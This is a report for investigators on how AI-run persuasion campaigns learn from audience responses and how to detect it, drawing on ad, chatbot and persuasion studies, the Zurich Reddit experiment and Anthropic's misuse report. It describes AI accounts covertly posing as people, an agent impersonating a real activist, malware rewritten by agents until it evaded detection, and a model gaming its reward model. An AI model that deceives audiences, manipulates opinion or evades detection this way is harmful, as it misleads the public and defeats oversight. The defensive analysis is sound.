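# Detecting AI persuaders that learn from live audiences

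## What it means to optimize an AI persuader on a live audience

An AI persuader is a language model, or a group of accounts run by one, used to change what people believe or do. Its live audience is the real people who encounter it while using a platform normally, as opposed to paid test subjects or simulated users. Some persuaders are open about what they are, like a shop's sales chatbot. Others take part in coordinated inauthentic behavior, the platforms' term for accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people about who they are. Operators of either kind can practice live optimization, which means repeatedly recording how the audience responds and using that record to make later messages work better. An outside investigator can see the posts and some of the responses, but not the operator's prompts, notes or training runs.

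### One cycle of an invented campaign

The following campaign and its numbers are invented. A city is about to vote on a congestion charge. An operator who wants the charge to fail runs 200 accounts that pose as residents, and a language model writes three posts a day for each of them, or 4,200 a week. Every post urges a no vote with one of four arguments: the charge costs too much, it is unfair to shift workers, it will push dangerous traffic into side streets, or it insults the character of the city. These arguments are the campaign's variants. The share of posts that each variant gets is the campaign's allocation. In the first week, the operator splits the posts evenly, giving each variant 1,050.

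A campaign needs a reward signal, meaning a measured response that it tries to raise, such as likes, clicks or stated changes of mind. This operator uses a crude one and counts the posts that drew at least one reply from somebody outside the campaign. By Sunday, 84 of the posts about cost (8%) have drawn such a reply, along with 63 of those about fairness (6%), 126 of those about danger (12%) and 42 of those about the city's character (4%).

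On Monday the operator changes something, and the 200 accounts post again. More of the posts are now about dangerous side streets, more people reply, and the new replies guide the next change. Nobody has checked whether any resident has changed their vote. The campaign is still optimizing for replies, even though it may be getting more of them only because its posts annoy people more.

Campaigns differ in what they change to optimize the persuader. A person can rewrite the prompt, an agent can add to its notes, software can shift the allocation, or the operator can retrain the model.

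### People adjusting prompts by hand

The simplest method needs no special software. The operator reads the counts, opens the prompt that all 200 accounts share, and adds an instruction to lead with road safety and name a local school. What the operator learned is stored in their memory and in a few lines of the prompt.

Operations that combine people and AI will probably appear before fully autonomous ones, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) anticipate in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of risks in Mali and Ethiopia. In these mixed operations, people supply judgment, local knowledge and credible accounts, while the models produce content in volume, translate it and generate alternative framings to test.

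When people make small edits to a prompt, the accounts' posts should change gradually, at a human pace and with gaps when nobody is working. A complete rewrite would cause a more sudden change. People also tend to edit several things at once, so the topic, tone and length of the posts may all change together.

### An agent that keeps notes

An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can act, see the results and act again. It can do the operator's Monday job itself. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) breaks the process into three steps: the model reads the record of its own attempts and writes short lessons, it judges which lessons help, and the software puts a selection of them into the prompt for later tasks. In the invented campaign, a lesson might be "posts that name a street get more replies than posts about traffic in general". The model's weights,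 the internal numbers set during training, never change.

A reply count provides little feedback, but *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) shows that a model can improve this way with only one bit of feedback per attempt. An agent served simulated bank customers and was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. With notes, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without them. That figure shouldn't be applied to political campaigns, because all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and a bank's rules have right answers in a way that political persuasion doesn't. Notes built by one model also helped a different model, so an operator could switch models and keep the lessons.

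Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated something closer to a campaign. Ten AI agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag to forty other AI agents that played ordinary users, so the audience included no humans. In one version, the ten met privately every five time steps to review figures on how their recent posts had done. Each proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent merged these into a ranked list of five strategies for everyone to follow. One recurring strategy was to amplify whatever had already performed well. The simulated users re-shared the campaign's posts 1.19 times on average in this version, compared with 0.75 when the ten agents knew only their common goal. But the average already reached 1.02 when the agents knew who their teammates were and held no meetings, so the meetings can explain only part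 of the gain.

On a real platform, an agent that learns by keeping notes should shift its behavior gradually as lessons accumulate, perhaps at regular intervals if it reviews its results on a schedule. The best evidence of this learning is the notes themselves, which are kept off the platform. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of learning leaves text a person can read and inspect, so an investigator who obtains the notes may find the whole history written down.

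### Software that shifts the allocation

The third method leaves the variants alone and changes how often the accounts use each one. The usual tool is a bandit algorithm, which keeps trying several options but gives more use to those that have done best so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler choosing among several that look identical but pay out differently. A news site choosing a headline faces the same problem, because it learns only whether a reader clicks on the headline it showed, not whether they would have clicked on another. It has to test headlines on some readers to find out which is best (exploration), but it wants to show the rest the best one so far (exploitation).

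The software keeps a running estimate of each variant's success and corrects it after every post:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / number of posts so far

Suppose two of a variant's first ten posts drew a reply, so its estimated reply rate is 0.20. If the eleventh post also draws a reply, the reward is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.20 + 0.80/11, or about 0.27. If it doesn't, the reward is 0 and the estimate falls to about 0.18. The divisor grows with each post, so later posts tend to move the estimate less.

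A second rule uses the estimates to decide how often to post each variant. In one version, epsilon-greedy, which *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) describes, the software picks the current leader most of the time and picks at random for a small fixed share of rounds. If that share is 10% and there are four variants, the leader gets 92.5% of posts (the 90%, plus a quarter of the random 10%) and the others get 2.5% each. In the second week of the invented campaign, that is 3,885 posts about danger and 105 on each of the other themes. If the reply rates hold, the number of posts that draw a reply rises from 315 to about 485 without any improvement in the writing.

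Epsilon-greedy never stops testing variants that have performed poorly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) calls this fixed-rate exploration wasteful and presents Thompson sampling as an alternative. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each variant, which starts wide and narrows as results come in. For each post, it draws one value at random from every range and uses the variant with the highest draw. It uses weak variants less and less as the evidence against them grows.

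Investigators can look for a change in how often each message variant appears. The wording of each variant stays much the same, but the variants that drew the most response appear more often, while the others still appear occasionally. This shift is easiest to see when the variants are fixed texts. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) notes that in its own bandit system, a language model writes every message afresh, so each message has distinct wording and the options no longer form a finite list. In such cases, an investigator has to work out which posts count as the same variant before measuring how often each one appears.

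### Fine-tuning on logged responses

The last method is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. A covert operator would most likely fine-tune an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain on their own machines without the developer seeing.

The operator starts with a log of posts and what happened to each. The plainest approach is to train the model to imitate the posts that did well. A more ambitious one goes through a reward model, which is a second model that reads a message and predicts how well it will do. It can learn from yes-or-no outcomes (did anyone reply?) or from pairs in which one message beat another. With pairs, the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

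chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two messages have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula favors the messages that won in the log.

The reward model then stands in for the audience. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several messages for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring messages more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This can run for many thousands of rounds without anything appearing on the platform. A penalty usually limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The reward model's predictions are tested against real people's reactions only after the retrained model goes live.

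Meta has documented the whole loop for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a product that is neither covert nor political. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind these characters. For each new version, the team sampled recent conversations, trained reward models, retrained the chat model, and compared it with the old one on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies to sampled conversations. The team also used users' behavior, such as continuing to chat or giving a thumbs-up, to help select training examples, but found it too noisy to be the main reward. A covert operator with only likes and replies would have to rely on this noisier kind of signal, without the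 annotators' rankings.

Such an operator would have to keep retraining on new data from the audience because what a model learns from older data becomes less useful, as two of Meta's results show. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' favorite in about 73% of pairs from that period but in only 56% to 58% of pairs from later batches, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on prompts from Meta's latest traffic beat one trained on older prompts by 10.6% on Meta's measure of how deeply users engaged.

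Each retraining should abruptly change the style of every account that uses the model on the same day, and the style should then hold still until the next version. The change can also show up in features that nobody meant to alter. Emoji use in Meta's model spiked in versions 11 and 12, while the average length of its replies stayed between roughly 50 and 65 tokens (words or pieces of words). Version 12 had also learned to score well with the reward model, which was trained on user traffic, without engaging users more deeply. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time, well above the usual range, yet depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues measured emoji use in each version on prepared sets of prompts, so their figures show that unintended style changes happen and can be large, but not how visible they would be in a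 noisy public feed.

### Why the four look alike from outside

| Method | Where the lesson is kept | What the posts should show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts adjusted by hand | A person's head and the prompt | Gradual shifts at a human pace, with an occasional jump |
| An agent's notes | A text file or database | Gradual shifts, perhaps on a review schedule |
| A bandit algorithm | A table of estimates | A changing mix of variants whose wording stays stable |
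| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Abrupt steps in many features at once |

The differences the table leads us to expect will be less clear in real campaigns. All four methods would end with the invented campaign posting a lot about side streets and little about civic character, and the way the posts change over time is also weak evidence of which method was used. Epsilon-greedy jumps whenever a new variant takes the lead, which can look like retraining, while an operator who retrains a little every night produces a nearly smooth drift. Notes can behave like a bandit. In *Live-Evo* (2026), the software raises the weight of a stored lesson when using it improves results and lowers the weight when it does harm. An operator can also combine methods.

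A campaign that learns nothing can also leave the same traces. If the company behind a commercial model releases an update, every account that relies on it may change style overnight. Concentration on one kind of message isn't reliable evidence of learning either. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent 54 people daily messages encouraging exercise for four weeks and compared several ways of choosing among four motivational tactics. One was a language model that handled each message separately and had no access to earlier ratings. Both this model and a version that saw past ratings put 60% to 70% of their messages on a single tactic, stressing the benefits of exercise, which was also the tactic participants rated most helpful. The bandits, which were learning from the ratings, spread their messages more evenly. An observer who took concentration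 on the audience's favorite tactic as proof of learning would have wrongly flagged the model that had no access to ratings.

### Training beforehand, and personalization

An operator can also do all the optimizing before the first post, using old data or simulated users. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Singh and colleagues, who searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author that were close in time and similar in content but earned very different numbers of likes. They used the 1.57 million pairs they found to train a model to make text more persuasive. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) used the logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese platform to build a model that predicts likes, shares and dislikes, for use as a source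 of reward in training.

Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on stored arguments from an earlier persuasion study and tested it on 835 paid participants. After learning to imitate persuasive arguments, the model shifted attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than it had after an earlier training stage on conspiracy texts. Further training on pairs of winning and losing arguments produced no measurable improvement.

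Training of this kind can make a campaign more effective, but even complete platform records can't reveal it. The training is finished before the accounts start posting, and nothing they do afterwards depends on how anyone responds. Evidence would have to come from the operator's machines, a company whose services the operator used, or someone who knew about the training and disclosed it.

Personalization varies the message by person, and it need not involve any learning over time. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, the models wrote texts to fit each participant's profile, but the models stayed the same from the first participant to the last. Suppose the operator of the invented campaign fixes a rule before launch that sends parents the posts about danger and shift workers the posts about fairness. Parents then get the same treatment in week ten as in week one. The overall mix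 of posts can still change without any learning, because posts about danger increase if more parents join the conversation. An investigator therefore has to check whether the same sort of person gets different messages later on.

An AI persuader can also combine personalization with live optimization by running a contextual bandit on a live audience. This algorithm learns which option suits which context. Slivkins uses "context" to mean the information the algorithm has about a user before it acts, such as location or age. The sign of this combination is a slow change in which users get which options.

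### The projection of self-optimizing swarms

In January 2026 the journal *Science* published a policy forum, an article of expert argument with no new experiment in it, on swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate and adapt with little human oversight. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that such swarms could come to optimize themselves on engagement data and on what users write back. Given enough signals, they "may run millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the winning variants at machine speed, and go through more rounds than any human team. (An A/B test shows one version to some people and another version to others, and compares the responses.)

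The paper presents this as a projection. It says "may", makes the claim depend on sufficient signals, and states that it keeps documented trends apart from projections. The condition about signals matters because a model can write a million variants quickly, but people have to see them and respond. A million tests, each comparing just two posts, would take the 200 invented accounts about nine years. A swarm of many thousands of accounts would finish much sooner, but it would still need an audience large enough to tell its variants apart. In an October 2026 article with different co-authors, including Lutscher, Schroeder saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. The article also warns against treating coordination as autonomy. For an investigator, the absence of a swarm doesn't rule out live optimization either, because a person can do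 it with a spreadsheet and a prompt.

### The three questions

An investigation has to answer three questions, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Shared timing, text and infrastructure can help establish whether accounts belong to one operation, but they reveal almost nothing about whether that operation is learning. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the network among the campaign's agents was exactly as dense when the agents merely knew their teammates as when they also met to review results. Fan clubs and trade unions can be tightly coordinated too.

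An operation may be testing messages if its posts vary in a way that looks designed, with several versions of the same point spread over comparable audiences at comparable times. Variation alone isn't enough evidence, because an operator may reword posts only to get past a spam filter, and language models vary their wording by default. An operator may also run a careful test and then ignore the result.

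*Does the operation learn from the results?* A campaign shows response-dependence if its later messages depend on how people responded to its earlier ones. This is the hardest of the three questions to answer because drift, a measurable change over time in what the accounts say or do, has many other causes. Suppose that a lorry hits a cyclist in a side street during the second week of the invented campaign. Every opponent of the charge, honest or not, will now post about dangerous traffic, and the 200 accounts will look as though they had learned from the first week's replies. To show that they had, an investigator needs some reason to think that the accounts would have posted something different if the replies had been different. Weeks when the audience's response favoured one message and the news favoured another are more useful for this than any amount of drift.

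## What has been observed in commerce, research and covert campaigns

Companies openly train AI persuaders on the responses of live audiences, and several have published how much it helps. It is harder to tell whether covert campaigns do the same. Their operators have certainly used AI to write propaganda in bulk, and at least one built dashboards that count likes and views, but an operator can track these counts without learning from them. For each case, it therefore helps to ask whether anyone has shown that the operator measured responses, compared variants, or changed later messages because of the results.

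### Advertisements trained on clicks

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has used shoppers' clicks to train a language model that writes product titles. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model wrote five new titles for each of 200,000 products. For two weeks, the company used 5% of its traffic to test these titles against ones written by people. The team then picked out the AI titles that had a higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) than the human title for the same product. They paired each of these with the human title it had beaten and fine-tuned the model on about 500,000 such pairs.

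The retrained model then wrote titles for a million products it had not seen, and shoppers' clicks again decided between its titles and the human ones. Its title beat the human one for 60.2% of products, and its overall click-through rate was 4.76% higher. The same kind of model working from a simple prompt beat the human title for only 41% of products, and its click-through rate was 9.83% lower. When Alibaba deployed the trained system across the platform, the gain over human titles shrank to 1.11%, which is still worth a lot of money to a retailer that size.

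An earlier model, trained on 50,000 pairs, beat human titles only 42.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues blame noise, because most products get so few views in two weeks that a title can win by luck. They checked this by training separate models on products with different amounts of traffic. The model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, barely above chance, while the one trained on products with more than 500 views did so in 57.6%. As part of the remedy, they ran the same test twice in parallel and gave full weight only to titles that won both times. A covert operator whose posts each reach a hundred people would have similarly noisy data, and probably wouldn't have the resources to run every test twice.

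Meta also trained its ad-writing model on clicks, but the clicks came from ads that advertisers had already run. Many Facebook advertisers had tested several human-written texts for one ad while keeping the picture and target audience the same. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) turned these tests into about 7 million pairs of texts, in which one text had drawn more clicks than the other. They trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model, AdLlama, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which to run.

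For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate a curated set of ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative gain of 6.7%. That estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a range of about 1% to 13%. Those with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads.

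AdLlama's reward model picked the better of two new texts only about 57% of the time, yet training on its scores still raised clicks in the real world. A weak signal can be enough when there are millions of examples. Jiang and colleagues describe Meta's work as a single round of learning from historical audience data, and suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training as a next step. On the evidence of the two companies' papers, Alibaba took that step by training its model on how a live audience responded to AI-written messages.

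Both kinds of training can leave marks on the text. Meta's team had to penalize length because the model kept writing longer ads, and after too many training steps the model began to produce irrelevant or repetitive ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *RELATE*. They trained an ad model at Baidu, the Chinese search company, to raise predicted conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). Such models tend to settle on a few high-scoring phrases and templates, so the team penalized short word sequences that appeared too often. Their system raised the rate at which views led to conversions by 9.19% over Baidu's existing system.

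Growing message length and repeated stock phrases are therefore worth looking for in a suspected campaign. Their absence proves little, because people tire of repetition, which gives a competent operator the same reason Baidu had to train it away.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

In 2023, Chai Research, whose app offers AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, found a cheaper way to use its audience, by filtering its chatbot's replies instead of changing the chatbot's weights. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply and whether the user would press the button for a different one. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to every message, and the software sent the one with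 the highest score.

The team drew on a collection of 50 million partial conversations and tested the filter on randomly assigned groups of the app's users. Some of the results are missing from the draft, which has an "X" where a few of the numbers should be, but the main comparison is complete. It followed new users for thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
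|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Chai ultimately wanted people to return, but the obvious proxy, longer conversations, turned out to be a poor one, since the filter that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. An investigator should therefore work out which signal was available to a campaign and look for improvement in that signal rather than in the operator's ultimate goal.

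Chai's method also makes physical evidence harder to find. Anyone who seized the chatbot's weights before and after the change would find them identical, because everything learned from users was in a separate, much smaller reward model. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. Meta later built a similar cycle for its AI characters, the product that Nie and colleagues describe.

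### Persuasion experiments with paid participants

None of these companies measured whether anybody changed their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did, in experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults recruited through a paid survey site. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models set up to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They had to exchange at least two messages with the model to be paid, though conversations averaged seven.

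The team used early conversations to make later ones more persuasive. In one approach, they fine-tuned open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful dialogues. In another, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion, and used it to choose among at least twelve candidate replies at every turn, much as Chai had done.

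Choosing replies with the reward model made the open-weight models more persuasive by 2.32 percentage points. Imitation added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A small model that can run on a laptop had shifted opinions by about 6 points and now shifted them by about 9, roughly as much as a version of GPT-4o from the summer of 2024. The gain for commercial models averaged about 0.6 points.

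Imitation can work, and it was the step that helped in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues. At Alibaba, imitation and training on pairs both beat the human titles, with training on pairs ahead by a larger margin. An operator with a log of past successes therefore can't be sure in advance which use of it will work.

An operator might not need the log. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to pack its argument with facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade, almost exactly what the reward model had added to the open-weight models. The two improvements also looked alike. The reward model led the open-weight models to make about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. If an investigator notices a campaign's posts filling up with dubious statistics, the cause may be training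 or one new line in a prompt.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn persuasion from people's responses. They are weaker evidence about live audiences, who aren't paid and rarely fill in a questionnaire before and after reading a post. On most platforms, an operator never finds out who was convinced.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster publicly awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts run by language models to compete for deltas, without telling the forum's users or moderators.

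The researchers reported their early results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View*, which doesn't name its authors. They wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go*).

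The software filtered out new posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas before the experiment began. In every condition, the software generated sixteen replies, a language model judged them in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The winning reply usually appeared about fifteen minutes after the original post.

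| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments on the forum | 3% | 2–3% |

The abstract gives only rates, based on 478 comments. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 comments earned a delta. Jaidka and Ahmed cite publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account.

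The comparison with humans somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The researchers dropped every post that its author later deleted, which removed more than half of their data, and people who delete their posts may differ from those who stay to award a delta. The software also skipped questions about recent events, while the human figure covers direct replies on the forum in general. The researchers did check that speed, topic and readability could not explain the result. A gap of three to six times is large enough that some of the advantage is probably real, but the ratio can't be assumed to hold on other platforms.

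The fine-tuned model performed poorly, but the comparison wasn't a fair test of learning from an audience. The fine-tuned condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the difference may come from the choice of models.

The fine-tuned model also did not learn from the people it was arguing with. It was trained on other people's earlier comments that had won deltas, and no step in the published design sent new deltas back to any of the models. The Zurich team did measure a live audience's responses in a randomized test of three approaches. If the team had moved more posts to the winning approach in the second month, it would have been practicing live optimization, which would have required only a small software change or a few hours of a researcher's time.

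#### Why the counts differ

Accounts of the experiment give different numbers because they count different things. The researchers wrote their abstract while the experiment was still running. They reported comments on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after they excluded deleted posts. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the archive that moderators later released with Reddit's permission. It holds 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so a few discussions contain more than one.

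That leaves some 450 discussions in the archive that the abstract doesn't cover. Some of the comments may date from after the researchers did their count. Others come from elsewhere on Reddit, since the archive spans five forums, and the accounts may have posted there to look like ordinary users. The experiment used 34 accounts, but the archive has comments from only 33. The right denominator is 478 for the success rates and 1,532 for studying how the accounts wrote.

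#### What Reddit's filters caught

Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts and missed 13. These figures alone are not enough to judge how well the filters detect AI, because they don't show what triggered them. Platforms commonly look for signs of spam, such as new accounts with little history or several accounts on one connection, and a person running 34 accounts by hand could trigger the same filters. Posting volume is an unlikely explanation, since the archive averages about 46 comments per account over four months, or one every two or three days.

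The researchers say that users in the discussions never suggested the comments might be the work of AI. The text may therefore have passed as human, and the filters may have flagged the accounts for their behavior, which would suggest that reading posts is a poor way to find AI persuaders. This remains a guess until someone learns why the filters flagged each account. In either case, learning played no part in the accounts' detection.

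#### How the accounts argued

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label all the released comments and found that in 43% the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived a trauma. About 46% mentioned the identity of the other person or of a group under discussion. Three-quarters appealed to outside sources, and 93% contained some form of disagreement or correction, which the forum's rules require.

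Human commenters on the same forum appeal to authority far less often, according to earlier studies that the two researchers cite. The researchers did not compare human and AI comments from the same discussions, so differences in topic could explain part of the contrast. The AI comments were also very uniform in length, with half of them between 200 and 256 words.

The archive doesn't show which condition produced which comment, so nobody outside the Zurich team can use it to check whether the fine-tuned model wrote differently from the others. That comparison would have been a rare chance to see how training on an audience's verdicts affects a covert account's writing style.

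### Covert campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can sometimes see an operator at work before anything reaches the public, but it can't follow the campaign once the posts go out. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes nine sets of influence operations that used Claude. They came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and their operators ranged from state officials to marketing firms.

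#### The Malaysian dashboards

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections and aimed it mainly at Malaysia. It ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, sorted voters by parliamentary constituency using census and electoral data, and fed a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The operators used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views for each politician they were promoting or attacking. For one senior official's account, the dashboard showed figures in the millions.

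But those likes and views came from the fake accounts. The dashboard let the user choose how many artificial views each target should get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. Operators can't learn which message works from numbers they chose themselves. The dashboards measured only delivery, and Anthropic could not confirm even that the deliveries took place. It found no sign that the campaign had spread to real communities.

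An investigator who obtains a dashboard like this one should check where its numbers come from before treating it as evidence of optimization. If the campaign's own accounts supply most of the engagement, the reward signal is close to useless and may even mislead the paying client.

#### The shared agent aimed at Iranians

Another operation had the kind of memory a learning agent would need. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group also known as the MEK, and to the group's political front. At least four of the operators worked for the front's official media. The operators shared an AI agent whose workspaces each kept long-term memory files. Over time, they added instructions to these files on banned words, approved sources, managing accounts and avoiding detection. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing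 each session.

The operators also had the AI impersonate a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they weren't talking to him. The network used some 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

This agent responded to its audience in the sense that it answered what people said to it, but that is live optimization only if lessons carry over to later conversations. The memory files could have held such lessons. Anthropic says they contained the operators' instructions and the group's founding doctrine, and doesn't report that anyone recorded which approaches had worked. A committee also approved content before it went out, which suggests that the group cared at least as much about keeping to its message as about improving it.

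#### Campaigns built to repeat themselves

Several of the other operations were set up in ways that made learning from the audience unlikely. In Bangladesh, one man used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude. A second program scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube as much as a month ahead, so they couldn't reflect anything viewers did after the videos were scheduled.

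A persona called "Deadshot", which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, began hundreds of sessions with the same file of doctrine about the Muslim Brotherhood. In Kenya, an operator ordered tweets in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. A pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic did measure performance, but that of its staff, using Claude to help grade employees' articles and recommend whom to fire.

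LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different countries. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, each with its tone adjusted to a region. The simpler explanation is that the agency was tailoring its product to different markets and clients. Publishing several versions for several audiences at the same time could easily be mistaken for testing, but Anthropic reports no comparison of the results.

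The LKM network would have had few audience reactions to compare. It published at least 8,913 articles, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement from real people. The same was true of most of the content across the nine cases. The operations with the widest genuine reach used state media, including FM and shortwave radio, where listeners can't respond with likes.

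#### Two neighboring cases

A surveillance product in the same report comes closer to live optimization, because it measured a real audience's views in order to recommend what to tell them. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connected to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor. The account's user had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf into demographic groups and infer their politics. The product's briefings listed public sentiment by nationality alongside recommended counternarratives. The user had also prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts. But Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had sent out the recommended messages, let alone measured the reaction and tried again.

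The report does include a complete loop, though in a case unrelated to persuasion. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software was detecting its malware, then rewrite and rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. So at least one covert operator has already automated the cycle of trying, measuring and revising. Its agents had a clear and immediate signal, because a scanner either flags a file or doesn't. An AI persuader would get much less useful feedback from a public that mostly scrolls past.

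### How likely a learning campaign is

| Case | Responses measured | Variants compared | Learning from the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's product titles (Chen and colleagues) | Live shoppers' clicks | Yes | Yes, from clicks on AI-written titles |
| Meta's ad text (Jiang and colleagues) | Live users' clicks | Yes | Once, from clicks on older human-written ads |
| Chai's chatbots (Irvine and colleagues) | Live users' continued chatting and requests for new replies | Yes | Yes, in a separate reward model |
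| Political persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Paid participants' stated opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Zurich experiment (*Can AI Change Your View*) | Live users' deltas | Yes | Only from comments made before it began |
| Malaysian platform (Anthropic) | Likes and views from its own fake accounts | None reported | None reported |
| Shared agent aimed at Iranians (Anthropic) | None reported | None reported | None reported |

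Fine-tuning on a live audience's responses is a documented commercial practice. Alibaba did it with product titles, and Meta did a version of it with its AI characters. Neither the Zurich experiment nor any of the influence operations in Anthropic's report is a documented case of a covert persuader doing the same. However, Anthropic cannot observe open-weight models that operators retrain themselves, so the absence of such cases from its report is only limited reassurance.

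The size of the audience gives a better idea of what is feasible. Suppose an operator wants to know which of two versions of a message draws more responses, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the response rates are p and q, each version needs about this many trials:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Telling a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%, a gap the size of the one Meta found, takes roughly 120,000 views of each version. Hardly any of the campaigns Anthropic describes could count on that many real readers. In the invented campaign against the congestion charge, the gap between posts about danger (12%) and posts about fairness (6%) would show up after about 350 posts on each theme, a third of the first week's output.

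Small campaigns can therefore learn crude lessons, such as which of four arguments annoys people most. Learning finer lessons about wording requires traffic on the scale of Facebook's or Alibaba's. An operator without that traffic can still train a model beforehand on responses to other people's posts, as Meta and the Zurich team both did. An investigator who suspects a campaign of a few hundred accounts should consider seriously from the start that it may be adjusted by hand or may be shifting its allocation among messages. The investigator should ask for much stronger evidence before accepting that the campaign has been retraining its model on its own audience's responses.

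## Which records are needed and who holds them

To show that a campaign learned from its audience, an investigator has to establish that the accounts posted something, people saw it and responded, the operator looked at the responses, and the accounts then posted something different. Every step leaves records, but different organizations hold them, and some records disappear within days.

### The records that the tests require

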